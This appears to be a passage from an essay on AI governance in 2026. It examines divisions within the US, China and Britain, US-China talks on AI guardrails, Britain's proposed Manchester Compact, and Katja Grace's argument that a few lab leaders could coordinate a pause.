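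The models are legal and the chairs have only made recommendations, so the companies aren't defying anyone. Their interests differ from those of legislators, who worry about dependence on China while start-ups need to keep their costs down. American developers are also divided. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that, within two days in July, Amodei called for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build open models, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for spreading powerful AI as widely as possible.

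This is the clearest evidence of the year against treating America as one actor, and it creates a problem for a slowdown. If American companies agreed to hold back their models, some of their customers could switch to Chinese ones. The Montreal Protocol's members dealt with a similar problem by refusing to buy CFCs from non-members. Such a ban would be harder to enforce for AI, because customs officers can't stop a model the way they can stop a shipment of refrigerant, and a company can download one in an afternoon and keep it permanently.

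### Divisions inside China

Evidence of this kind is much scarcer for China, and it is mixed. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Provincial officials had been doing so because each wanted the jobs and investment. In September the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Several had planned to order tens of thousands.

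The companies and the regulator clearly wanted different things. But the companies told their suppliers to stop work after the regulator gave its order, so treating them all as one actor works fairly well here. American companies that received a similar order would probably have gone to court.

This mildly favours a single-actor model for predicting what Beijing can make large companies do. It is much weaker evidence about small companies, or about the smugglers who have brought in so many American chips. It also doesn't show what Beijing will decide it wants, because the arguments before such orders mostly happen in private. America's divisions are easy to see because it has open courts, a divided Congress and executives who publish long essays. The lack of similar evidence from China is only weak evidence of unity. In the 1970s, for example, few outsiders could have guessed how little many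 Soviet diplomats knew about their country's biological weapons.

### Trump, Xi and the "joint guardrails"

The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI twice in the autumn. After they met in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when many things happened that neither leader had ordered. Such a channel is useful mainly to governments that expect accidents or disobedience on their own side, so setting one up suggests that neither government fully believes that it behaves as a single actor.

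They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

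The promise would have been easy to write down. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The absence of a written promise this time could mean that Bessent exaggerated, that the promise was informal, or that one side didn't want its generals to read it. Putnam's model, in which leaders negotiate at home and abroad at once, makes the last possibility plausible, since each leader can describe a vague agreement in the terms that work best at home. But two unified states that hadn't agreed on much would also produce vague statements, so the talks barely help to choose between the models.

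Amodei's position shows how the two governments could misread each other. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Both policies make sense to someone worried about dangerous AI and authoritarian power. But the *Global Times* reported in September that some Chinese experts already see calls for a slowdown as containment, and they may notice only the export controls.

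### Britain's proposed compact

On the day Amodei announced his delay, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

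The compact comes closest of the year's proposals to treating humanity as one actor with one interest. That may also make it easy to sign. The Chinese and US governments have both spoken of human control, and a statement of principles doesn't oblige either to build anything more slowly. Barrett's work on treaties suggests that many countries will join if membership requires little beyond what they would do anyway. A long list of signatures would therefore be poor evidence that humanity can act together, much weaker than a commitment to let foreign inspectors into data centres.

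Britain is also divided. A parliamentary committee called in September for a British AI bill, while Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* leans towards starting with domestic measures in the United States. Events in 2026 so far support starting domestically, since the Accord at least has dates and named companies, and nothing that Trump and Xi agreed on has either.

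### Grace's argument that few people decide

In April, before most of this had happened, the AI researcher Katja Grace asked in *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) why everyone assumed that coordination was so hard. She points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all said that AI is an enormous risk to humanity, and that all four are leading the race to build it. They are rich, powerful and clever, and she doubts that the difficulty of verifying a joint pause or getting others to cooperate would stop them if they talked it over and decided they wanted one. China's leader would have to agree too, but she questions why that would be a problem.

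This is a many-actor argument, and a useful corrective to gloomier ones, because five people who can telephone each other should find it easier to coordinate than five thousand strangers would. Events in September gave her argument some support, when all four men publicly backed the idea of slowing down within days of each other. The two presidents also showed that they could meet.

The difficulty comes earlier than Grace suggests, because the four don't all want a pause. Hassabis said in January that he would back one if everybody joined. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Grace could fairly reply that a pause is infeasible largely because people in Amodei's position say it is. But Amodei also thinks a pause is undesirable, because he believes companies can build AI safely and the benefits will be great. A phone call might change his mind about what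 the others would do, but it is less likely to persuade him that a pause is desirable.

Her argument also depends on how many people must agree to a pause. If each would agree with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, then with five people the chance that all agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With twenty, after adding Zuckerberg, the president, the antitrust authorities and the largest shareholders, it is about 1%. The real odds could be much better, because people who talk to each other don't decide independently, and each person who joins makes joining safer for the next. Even so, leaving out one person who can block the deal, such as Stalin in 1946, harms the forecast more than slightly misjudging the others.

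The employees are a more encouraging addition, because many of the people who would have to carry out a pause might welcome one if their leaders agreed to it. So far, 1,224 people at the frontier developers have signed a request for ways to slow down. Their support matters because OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they could overrule their own board, so a chief executive's decision may be less reliable without staff support.

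A joint pause by the four could also be worthwhile without Xi. American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a pause of a few months might still leave the four in the lead. It could last longer if Chinese developers depend on American progress as heavily as Kokotajlo thinks. Even a few months would be far longer than Anthropic's two or three days. But Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years. A pause that long would require Xi's involvement.
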